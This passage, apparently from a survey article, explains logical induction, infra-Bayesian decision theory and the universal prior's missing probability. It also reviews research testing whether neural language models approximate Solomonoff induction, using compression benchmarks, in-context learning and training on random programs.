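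Its second important property concerns facts that look random. One example uses the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number far too long to write out. The sentence "the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7" is easy to write but usually hopeless to check. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no efficient method, even one that uses the inductor's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which 7s are more common or less common than that, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader that sold 1,000 shares would receive $150, with an expected payout of about $100. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, so the result depends on assuming it.

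Logical induction also applies to observations. The formal language can include symbols that the axioms leave undetermined, which can represent an agent's percepts, such as the bits of a webcam image. Given unlimited computing time, the inductor assigns probabilities to strings of these symbols that dominate Solomonoff's universal prior. It also gives positive probability to some kinds of sequence that the universal prior rules out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that this doesn't contradict the universality of Solomonoff's prior, because the inductor's limiting probabilities are harder to compute than any hypothesis in Solomonoff's class.

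On any particular day, however, the inductor's prices are computable, so Putnam's construction still produces a computable sequence that defeats them. This doesn't contradict logical induction's guarantee, which is weaker than the one Putnam required. The guarantee is that the inductor will learn patterns that a computer can generate efficiently, and computing Putnam's sequence requires running the inductor itself, which is too slow to count as efficient.

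### Limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force and takes an enormous amount of time. They see it, like Solomonoff induction, as an ideal that might inspire usable methods.

Its guarantees also hold only in the limit. The inductor may misprice the first billion theorems in a sequence and still meet the criterion, and no program can calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. A computer could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching both for a proof and for a level that the price fails to stay above after the calculated day. An unprovable sentence's price settles below $1, so one of the two searches would always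 succeed. The computer could therefore decide provability for every sentence, which no program can do.

For the same reason, the inductor can remain surprisingly uncertain about general laws. In the example of the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, there may be a proof for each input but no single proof that covers all inputs. The inductor then learns to assign high probability to an output of 0, 1 or 2 on each input, but its probability for the general law stays below 1 forever. By contrast, the universal prior's probability that all future ravens are black approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with consistent limiting beliefs can become certain of every true law of this kind as it works through the examples.

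Logical induction is not a theory of action. An agent can't focus the inductor on a question that matters for its next decision. To compare actions, the agent also needs reasonable beliefs about the consequences of those it won't take. Once the theorem prover has established which action the agent takes, the inductor's probability for the others goes to zero, and no theorem guarantees that its beliefs about their consequences are reasonable. One way to extend the idea to decisions is to treat each efficiently computable hypothesis as a promise of reward. The agent tests every hypothesis infinitely often and follows those for which it receives the promised reward. This replaces beliefs about untried actions with trials, so it suits recurring decisions where the agent can survive its mistakes.

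### Sets of distributions

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, began with agents that act. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they point out that learning theory has classical results for prediction when no hypothesis is true, but few for reinforcement learning. In most theories of this case, the learner looks for the available hypothesis that best approximates the truth. Kosoy and Appel instead want the agent to learn true properties of its environment, such as "every other bit is a 0".

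Suppose the even-numbered bits of a stream are always 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Any single probability distribution has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, and these may be badly wrong. Kosoy and Appel's hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. These distributions agree about the even bits, but the probabilities they assign to an odd bit being 1 cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call such a set a credal set, and the study of such sets imprecise probability.

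An agent that only predicts doesn't need the set here. By the result of Lattimore and colleagues on selected bits, Solomonoff's normalized predictor also learns the even bits, however irregular the odd ones are. The set makes a difference when the agent has something to lose. Consider two bets:

| Bet | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Expected gain if odd bits are fair coin flips | Lowest expected gain in the set |
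|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next even bit is 0 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| The next odd bit is 0 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.25 | −$1.00 |

An agent certain that the odd bits are coin flips accepts both bets. If someone who can predict its bets writes the odd bits, the agent loses a dollar every time it takes the second bet. An infra-Bayesian agent ranks each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, so it accepts the first bet and declines the second. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst member of the set. Murphy is a device for calculating a guarantee, and the agent usually does better than that when nothing is working against it.

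### Updating without changing one's mind

Kosoy and Appel show that an agent can abandon a good plan if it updates a set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each member separately. In their example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible worlds, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two worlds.

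After tails, saying "tails" is clearly best. After heads, if the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0. But the two plans were not equally good before the toss, when the coin could still land tails. The table includes the expected reward from tails, which is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second.

| Answer after heads | First world | Second world | Worst case |
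|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore say "tails". To do so after seeing heads, it has to remember the reward it would have expected if the coin had landed the other way. In Kosoy and Appel's update rule, each member of the set consists of the probabilities of the histories that are still possible, not yet rescaled to add up to one, and a number for the expected reward from the histories that did not happen. The agent then rescales the whole set together. Kosoy and Appel call suitable sets of such pairs infradistributions, and nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes them as a generalization of credal sets.

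This rule makes an agent's beliefs depend on its plans. If the agent would have said "heads" after tails, the amounts carried over are 0 and 0.25, and its best answer after heads changes to "heads". Two agents with the same hypotheses and the same record can therefore end up with different beliefs if their goals or plans differ, which never happens under Bayes' rule.

Worst-case planning also lets Kosoy and Appel handle environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. The hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, and in each of them an agent that contradicts the prediction gets an infinite reward. Murphy never picks an environment where that would happen, so the prediction always matches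 the agent's choice. The agent therefore earns $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Kosoy and Appel call this the Nirvana trick, and later came to see it as a natural consequence of the mathematics.

### What the agent can guarantee

When the hypotheses are sets, regret is redefined as the reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known which hypothesis was true, minus the reward it gets. An agent learns a class of hypotheses if its average regret goes to zero whichever hypothesis is true.

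In the simplest case, the agent's life consists of T episodes that don't affect one another. In each episode, the agent chooses one of K policies and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only the reward of the policy it chose, but it can still use a variant of the randomized method for following expert advice. Its expected total reward is then at most √(2TK ln K) below that of the best single policy. If a hypothesis is true and some policy guarantees an average reward of v per episode under it, that policy earns at least vT, so the agent expects at least vT − √(2TK ln K). With ten policies, the shortfall is at most about 0.07 per episode after 10,000 episodes and 0.007 after a million. The bound holds for every true hypothesis at once, even if nothing else about the world is predictable.

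*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended such guarantees to a broad range of problems in which each model gives a set of possible distributions for every decision. Nature may choose a distribution from the set in response to what the agent has already done. The paper did not address how much computation the agent needs.

These guarantees don't remove the problem of irreversible mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of two doors when there is no way back. Learning is possible in many settings without such traps, but there is still no general account of when an infra-Bayesian agent can learn.

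### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In November 2021 Kosoy applied the theory to embedded agents. The podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022) introduces the result as a theory of naturalized induction, the problem that Soares could not yet write down as a formula.

A hypothesis in this theory covers both the state of the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses the connection between them to determine which computations the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a computation if a different result would have required a different physical state. If a calculator shows 391 after someone enters 17 × 23, its display depends on the product in this way, while the temperature of a nearby rock does not. An embedded agent can treat its own program as one more computation and consider where, if anywhere,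 the world runs it.

The agent therefore doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis to connect physics to its percepts. This might also weaken the argument that the universal prior is malign, because a physicalist hypothesis doesn't need bits to locate the agent's sensor.

A strange drawback of the theory is that the agent can never count it as a loss when the world runs one more computation. It therefore could not aim to prevent a simulation of someone suffering, though many people would consider that a reasonable goal. The definition also assumes far more computing power than any real agent has.

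### Is the worst case the right case?

An agent that plans for the worst can fail to use partial knowledge. If the odd bits in the earlier example behave like fair coin flips, an agent that declines a thousand of the $1.50 bets gives up $250 on average. Infra-Bayesians can reply that the agent may put ordinary weights on several sets and average their worst cases. If it gives weight w to the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair coin flips and the rest to complete ignorance about them, the bet is worth 0.25w − (1 − w) dollars, so the agent accepts it when w is above 0.8. But any particular choice of sets and weights seems no easier to justify than a choice of universal machine.

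Worst-case planning also fails when the set of possible worlds is too wide. If the set includes a world in which the agent gets no reward whatever it does, every policy has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in worst-case performance, which these agents are designed to maximize. This result supports the method for anyone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't address the objection that caution can lower average performance too much.

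### The universal prior's missing probability

Martin and colleagues interpreted the universal prior's missing probability, which belongs to programs that stop printing, as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider ignorance an equally natural interpretation, because a program that stops printing may just make no further prediction. On this reading, the prior represents a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the prior gives it.

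The toy machine that stalls on a quarter of its inputs shows the difference. Its next bit is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to the bit 0 and a value of 0.4 to the bit 1.

| Treatment of the missing 1/4 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Death, valued at 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.70 |
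| Solomonoff's normalization | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.4 | 0.80 |

The worst-case calculation assigns the missing quarter to the less valuable bit. The result is a Choquet integral. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this integral equals AIXI's usual value when rewards are never negative and can be 0. The worst continuation of a history is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

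When 0 is not a possible reward, the two readings can lead to different actions. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action always earns 1, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, and the agent should play safe. If it means ignorance, the worst future the agent considers after the percepts end has a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. Worst-case reasoning leads this agent to take more risk because the futures it considers don't include death.

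Under the ignorance reading, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below if the utility function is suitable. This is not generally possible under the death reading when rewards can be negative. But this advantage doesn't directly make AIXI's actions easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that reading it as ignorance does not by itself justify planning for the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of normalizing the prior might be better than either reading.

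## Neural networks as general inductive learners, from 2023

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are incomputable, and logical induction is far too slow to use. But engineers have trained large neural networks only to predict the next piece of a text, and a single network can translate, write code and solve mathematical problems without separate training for each task. Some researchers argue that these networks perform general induction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may be among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff Induction* (Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry) discusses a blunter version of the claim and warns that the slides presenting it are oversimplified.

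To resemble Solomonoff's predictor, a network would have to learn from the sequence it is given as a Bayesian mixture does, cover a very wide range of hypotheses, and favour the simple ones. Researchers have tested for all three properties, mostly in networks much smaller than the leading models.

### Next-symbol prediction is compression

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its log loss on a huge collection of text. Solomonoff's regret bound uses the same loss.

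Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss on the text. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part in the same way, and so on. The table applies this to the string 0101, using the earlier agent with three hypotheses (a fair coin, alternation and all zeros).

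| Next bit | Probability the agent gave it | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 0 to 24/32 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 12/32 to 24/32 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 12/32 to 22/32 |
| 1 | 9/10 | 13/32 to 22/32 |

The compressor then writes the shortest binary code whose whole range fits inside the last interval. Here the code is 100, which covers the numbers from 16/32 to 20/32. This saves only one bit out of four, but a thousand alternating bits also need only three, because the agent's probability for the whole string never falls below 1/4. In general, the file is at most two bits longer than the total log loss. To decompress it, the receiver runs the same predictor and checks at each step which part of the interval contains the code.

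A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If adding a 0 makes a compressed file one bit longer and adding a 1 makes it three bits longer, the implied weights are 1/2 and 1/8, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

### Text models that compress pictures and speech

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this equivalence to test the generality of language models. Their largest was Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on web pages, program code and books. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, recorded speech and random bytes. They compared its compression with that of PNG for images, FLAC for sound, and gzip and LZMA2 for any type of data.

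| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random bytes | Text, with the network's size added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 107.8% | 89.5% |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% | 17.7% |
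| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% | 14,008.3% |

The percentages give the compressed size as a share of the original. Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it had trained on neither kind of data. It also had to start afresh every 2,048 bytes, while the ordinary programs in the table could use the whole file. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small network, which had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of images and speech.

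The last column shows the weakness of the result. Decompressing the file also requires the network, and Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress about 1.4 terabytes of images before it saved any space compared with LZMA2. In Solomonoff's theory, the length of the predictor's program also counts, so Chinchilla is a very long hypothesis.

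It is also fair to leave out the parameters if the sender transmits a short training program instead and the receiver repeats the training while decompressing. The compressed size is then the length of that program plus the network's total loss as it learns. Some of the best compressors work this way. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural methods lead both the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, and the Large Text Compression Benchmark. NNCP, one of the top programs on the benchmark, trains its network on the file while compressing it. This is much closer to Solomonoff's problem than training a chatbot is, because the program starts with almost no knowledge and learns from one sequence.

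In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for networks small enough to compress competitively even when their own size is added to that of the compressed data. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images and audio. Even small models did well on several kinds of data at once, but they transferred poorly to kinds missing from their training. The researchers contrast this with the large language models. Compressing unfamiliar kinds of data therefore seems to depend on scale as well as next-symbol training.

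### Learning without changing the parameters

Chinchilla's parameters did not change while it compressed the images. It could learn about an image only from the earlier bytes of the piece it was compressing, which formed its context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A network can learn to do this by training on many different sources. Suppose it is trained on millions of short sequences, each from a different coin, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally probable. Laplace's rule, which is the mixture over all these coins, achieves the lowest average loss. To match it, the network must in effect count the ones in its context while its parameters stay fixed.

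The same holds for any collection of sources. If training picks a source at random and then draws a sequence from it, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the sources. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other predictor reaches the same loss. A perfectly trained network therefore makes the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Its prior is the frequency of each kind of source in the training data. Genewein and colleagues call such a network an amortized Bayesian predictor, because training does the computationally demanding part of the calculation once, in advance. The result holds only if the network is large enough to represent the mixture and the training method finds the best parameters.

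Such a network would share the limits of any mixture. After a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails, it predicts almost as it would for a coin known to land heads 70% of the time. But no prompt can make it learn a source to which training gave no weight. Also, no series of tosses can make it predict as if the coin's chance of heads were either 20% or 80% and nothing in between, because the posterior concentrates around a single value.

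Real language models only partly match the theory. For exchangeable data, where order carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current probability must equal the average of its possible probabilities one step later, weighted by how likely it considers each. After a single 1, for example, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 to a 1 on the next toss. This probability then rises to 3/4 if the toss is a 1 (probability 2/3) or falls to 1/2 if it is a 0 (probability 1/3), which averages to 2/3. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property and found systematic violations. *Everything Is Prediction* adds that language models' predictions change with the order of the examples in a prompt.

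These findings rule out an exact match with a mixture of sources like coins. They are weaker evidence against Bayesian behaviour in general, because order usually carries information in the texts language models train on, and a mixture over such texts might reasonably treat the order of examples as a clue.

### Training on random programs

A network trained on ordinary text learns a prior that reflects what people write. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to give networks Solomonoff's prior instead. Running a universal machine on random bits produces samples from this prior, so a perfect network trained on unlimited samples would become the universal predictor. In practice, the programs that generate the samples can run only for a limited time, and the network can at best learn a computable approximation of the prior.

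The researchers designed a programming language with seven instructions and ran random programs in it for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. They compared five designs, including LSTMs, which read a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, and Transformers, which can look back at every symbol in their context and are the basis of today's language models.

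On the outputs of new random programs, larger networks had lower losses, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict, as Solomonoff's theory would suggest. Nobody can calculate the universal predictor's loss, so the researchers used an upper limit on it. If they could shorten the program behind an output to 60 bits, for instance, the universal predictor would lose at most about 60 bits on that output. The networks had losses below this limit. But the limit is loose because the output may have shorter programs that nobody found, so the result does not show how close the networks came to the universal predictor.

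An experiment in which the optimal predictor was known gave clearer evidence. Each sequence came from a random source in which the probabilities for the next bit depended on the last few bits, up to 24. Context tree weighting, the method that Veness and colleagues used in their version of AIXI, is the exact Bayesian mixture for such sources. On 6,000 test sequences, the largest Transformer matched its performance, and in the example shown, their predictions were almost identical. This is good evidence that a network with fixed parameters can carry out Bayesian learning over a large class of hypotheses, although that class is far smaller than the set of all programs.

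The same networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024, the LSTMs performed best and the Transformers failed. This failure is a serious fault in a would-be universal predictor, since the value of the regret bound is that it holds for a record of any length. Transfer to other problems was also limited, as Transformers trained on random programs showed only a small gain in accuracy on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

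*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) applied the idea to real text. Its training data came from LSTMs with random parameters rather than from random programs. These LSTMs turned meaningless strings of characters into strings with some structure. Bloem passed many of the outputs through further random LSTMs to add more layers of computation, then trained Transformers on about 20 million of the results. This training used no real documents.

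Without further training, the networks trained on random computation predicted English Wikipedia, a German book and program code much better than chance. They also did better than a simple statistical method that counts which characters have followed the last few characters in the same context. Larger networks did better on the real data. A network trained on random computation also learned faster when Bloem then trained it on Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system. It reached its final level of performance about a million examples sooner than a network without the earlier training, though the final levels were similar. This comparison leaves out the 20 million random examples, so the earlier training saves training overall only if many later tasks share it.

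The failures were on simple artificial tasks. In one, each group of six random bits is followed by the same six bits in reverse. A predictor that had learned the rule would lose half a bit per character on average, because each random group determines the reversed group after it. A very short program generates such data, so the universal predictor would soon learn the rule, but Bloem's networks did not. They also did only slightly better than the counting method on strings of successive whole numbers. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for these experiments.

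The theory behind the method has a related limit. With n rounds of random computation, the data cover everything a universal machine can print in about n steps, but the guaranteed weight shrinks exponentially with n. At 10 bits per step, for example, a pattern that takes 100 steps to compute could add 1,000 bits of loss.

### The price of imperfect training

A real network never reaches the lowest possible loss exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the Bayesian guarantee remains when the network's expected loss over a whole training sequence exceeds that of the perfect mixture by η bits. For a source with weight w, the total squared error is at most about

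1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term comes from the ideal predictor, and the second can be much larger. If w is 2^−20 and η is only 0.01, the first term is 20 and the second is over 10,000.

Li and Teng show that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a deterministic source has weight 2^−20, and its first few bits are so unusual that the mixture gives them a probability of about 2^−20. Suppose also that a predictor is perfect except that, after exactly these bits, it treats the next 10,485 bits as coin flips. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but the unusual opening appears in only about one in a million training sequences, so together they add at most 0.01 bits to the average. A user whose data come from this source gets more than 10,000 useless predictions. In Solomonoff's mixture, infinitely many sources allow extra loss of this order.

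By contrast, the imperfection adds only about 0.7η to the squared error, or 0.007 in the example, when the error is averaged over sources as they were weighted in training. The theorem offers an explanation of how a model can do very well on benchmarks and badly on rare problems. It shows that such errors are compatible with low training loss, but not where the errors of real networks lie. If no kind of source is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error grows only in proportion to log C + Cη. This suggests lowering C by adding examples of rare but important kinds of problem to the training data.

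*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to agents. When an agent plans with a learned model, its actions determine which of the model's predictions matter. If the training data came from someone who almost never pulled a particular lever, the model may be badly wrong about that lever with almost no increase in training loss. A planner that maximizes predicted reward tends to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

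The two kinds of rarity can multiply. If a new policy reaches some situations 1,000 times as often as the training policy did, the term η/w may grow to 1,000 × η/w. The full product applies only when the agent can tell from its percepts that it is in the rare environment, because the rarity of the true environment adds nothing while all environments look alike.

Suwandi also bounds the error in an agent's estimate of its average reward across the environments in the mixture. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, η is 0.0001, and the agent has a 5% chance of entering situations that it reaches more than 100 times as often as the training policy did. The estimate is then wrong by at most 0.05 + √(0.35 × 100 × 0.0001), or about 0.11. The bound is useful only to someone who knows which situations the training data covered. It also assumes a model that predicts how the world responds to given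 actions, and a network trained on whole transcripts, including the actions, may not be such a model.

### How much of the i.i.d. setting survives

Training a language model still resembles the problem that statistical learning theory solves. The training program draws documents in random order from a fixed collection, and developers measure success on other documents from the same source. But each document is a long ordered sequence, and predicting the text within it is similar to Solomonoff's problem.

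| | PAC learning | Large sequence model | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate labelled examples | Separate documents, each an ordered sequence | One sequence |
| i.i.d. assumption | In training and in use | Roughly true of whole documents in training, often false in use | None |
| Order | Irrelevant | Matters within a document, mostly lost between documents | Matters throughout |
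| Learning after training | None | From the context only, unless someone trains it further | Never stops |
| Source of the prior | A restricted class of rules | Frequencies in the training data, and the network's own biases | Program length |

The earlier example of labels that reverse every 1,000 steps illustrates this mixed arrangement. Suppose the record is cut into documents of 100 steps, and training shuffles them. Nearly every document then follows a single rule, either "copy" or "flip". The network can learn to identify the rule from the first pair or two, so it does far better than a learner that sees only shuffled pairs. But it cannot learn when the next reversal is due, because no document contains two reversals. To learn that, it would need longer documents or step numbers in the text. For real events, dates might serve as step numbers, but only if the documents contain them.

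When a model is in use, even the rough i.i.d. assumption fails, because people ask about events after the end of training and an agent's own actions change what it sees next. The context also has a limited length and usually starts empty, whereas Solomonoff's predictor keeps its complete history. Suwandi proves that discarding part of the history sets a lower bound on η that no amount of training can remove.

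### The simplicity of random networks

Large networks can represent so many functions that a bound based on the VC dimension gives little information about how well they generalize. They may still generalize if they favour some functions over others. Wilson's *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (2025) argues that soft biases towards simplicity explain generalization. A soft bias gives less weight to complicated functions without excluding any.

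The counting argument for short programs shows why this can work. Fix a weight w for every function before seeing any data, with all the weights adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m random examples has a test error of at most

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With δ = 0.05, a function of weight 2^−1000 needs about 7,000 examples for a guaranteed error of at most 10%. The formula does not include the size of the class. But the draws still have to be i.i.d., and the guarantee is useful only if a function with a fairly large weight fits the data. Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, make the similar point that theory predicts simpler models generalize better when the data come from a simple source.

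Mingard and colleagues (2025) looked for such weights in untrained networks. As Sterkenburg describes the experiment, they chose a network's parameters at random, recorded which function it computed from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, and repeated this many times. Simple functions came up far more often than they would if all functions were equally likely. Seven inputs, for example, have 128 possible combinations and so allow 2^128 functions, and if these were equally likely, nobody would expect to see the same one twice. A function's frequency was roughly 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and changing how the parameters were chosen made little difference.

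A similar effect makes short programs likely on a universal machine. If the input is 100 random bits and the program takes up only the first 20, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 different inputs give the same result. In a network, many parameter settings can produce the same simple function.

The experiment measured complexity with a standard compression method that looks for repeated pieces in a string. This method assigns low complexity to 010101..., but it would assign high complexity to the binary digits of π, even though a short program prints them. So the experiment found a bias towards repetitive functions, which is narrower than a bias towards short programs.

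Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two kinds of simplicity mathematically. They start from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings make the same predictions. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient λ. In an ordinary model λ is half the number of parameters, but it is smaller when many settings are equally good. For n independent draws from one distribution, they prove that

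−ln M(data) ≤ n Lₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a term that stays bounded.

M is the universal prior, Lₙ is the average loss of the best parameter setting, and m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the set of best settings.

Suppose a coin is fair and a model gives the probability of heads as 1/2 + ab, with a and b between −1/2 and 1/2. The model gives the right probability whenever a = 0 or b = 0. It has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas an ordinary two-parameter model has λ = 1 and m = 1. After a million tosses, the terms with λ and m add up to about 6 bits for this model and about 20 for the ordinary one.

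The proof builds one program that imitates Bayesian learning:

1. Divide the possible parameter settings into cells, and pick a cell at random according to the prior.
2. Before printing item number t, divide the current cell further and pick again, until the probabilities at any two settings within it differ by a factor of at most e^(1/t²).
3. Print an item at random, using the setting at the centre of the cell.

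The errors multiply to a factor of at most e^(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), about 5.2, however long the data are. The program therefore gives any data the same probability as exact Bayesian learning, up to that factor. Solomonoff's mixture includes this program, so the bound follows from dominance.

The inequality shows only that the universal prior predicts about as well as Bayesian learning with a given network. The claim about neural networks requires the reverse, that the network predicts about as well as the universal prior. *Proof idea*, an early sketch, aims to show a limited version of this, in which Bayesian learning with a Transformer or a recurrent network is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with bounded resources. Even a complete proof would cover only Bayesian learning over all parameter settings, while actual training adjusts a single setting step by step.

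### Whether the label explains anything

Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method approximates Solomonoff's predictor on some universal machine applies to neural networks too, so calling a network such an approximation explains nothing by itself. One can design the machine so that, within given limits on program length and running time, the only program it runs is the chosen predictor. Even Reichenbach's straight rule, which assigns probability 1 to another 1 after a single 1, would count as an approximation. Sterkenburg finds the result of Mingard and colleagues interesting because it identifies a particular bias, and he thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit that bias.

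The objection is decisive against the bare label but has less force against experiments that fix the comparison in advance. When a Transformer matches context tree weighting on 6,000 sequences, the result doesn't depend on a machine chosen afterwards. Grau-Moya and colleagues also fixed their programming language before training, so it is meaningful to ask how closely a network approaches that language's prior, even though they had only a loose limit to measure it against. But the choice of language remains arbitrary, and it matters in practice. In Bloem's tests, random LSTMs seem to have been a better source of training data than the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Bloem suggests that the biases of LSTMs may suit natural language, or that graphics processors can do more LSTM computation in the same time.

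*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the evidence from compression. A predictor can reach a low log loss by exploiting statistical regularities, such as common letter combinations, without giving any weight to the short programs behind the data. The paper accepts that a network may also carry out real algorithms internally, but argues that good compression does not prove it. The objection applies directly to the photographs and speech that Chinchilla compressed. Nobody knows the shortest program for a photograph, and much of the saving may come from neighbouring pixels tending to be alike.

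According to the paper's title, further progress depends on "symbolic model synthesis", or producing models as explicit formulas or programs. Anyone can measure the length of an explicit program and run it on new cases to see where it fails. A neural network's hypotheses are spread over its parameters, so researchers have to infer them from its predictions. Artificial data make this easier because the shortest rule is known, or nearly known. On Bloem's reversed bits, for example, any loss above half a bit per character measures how far the network is from finding the rule.
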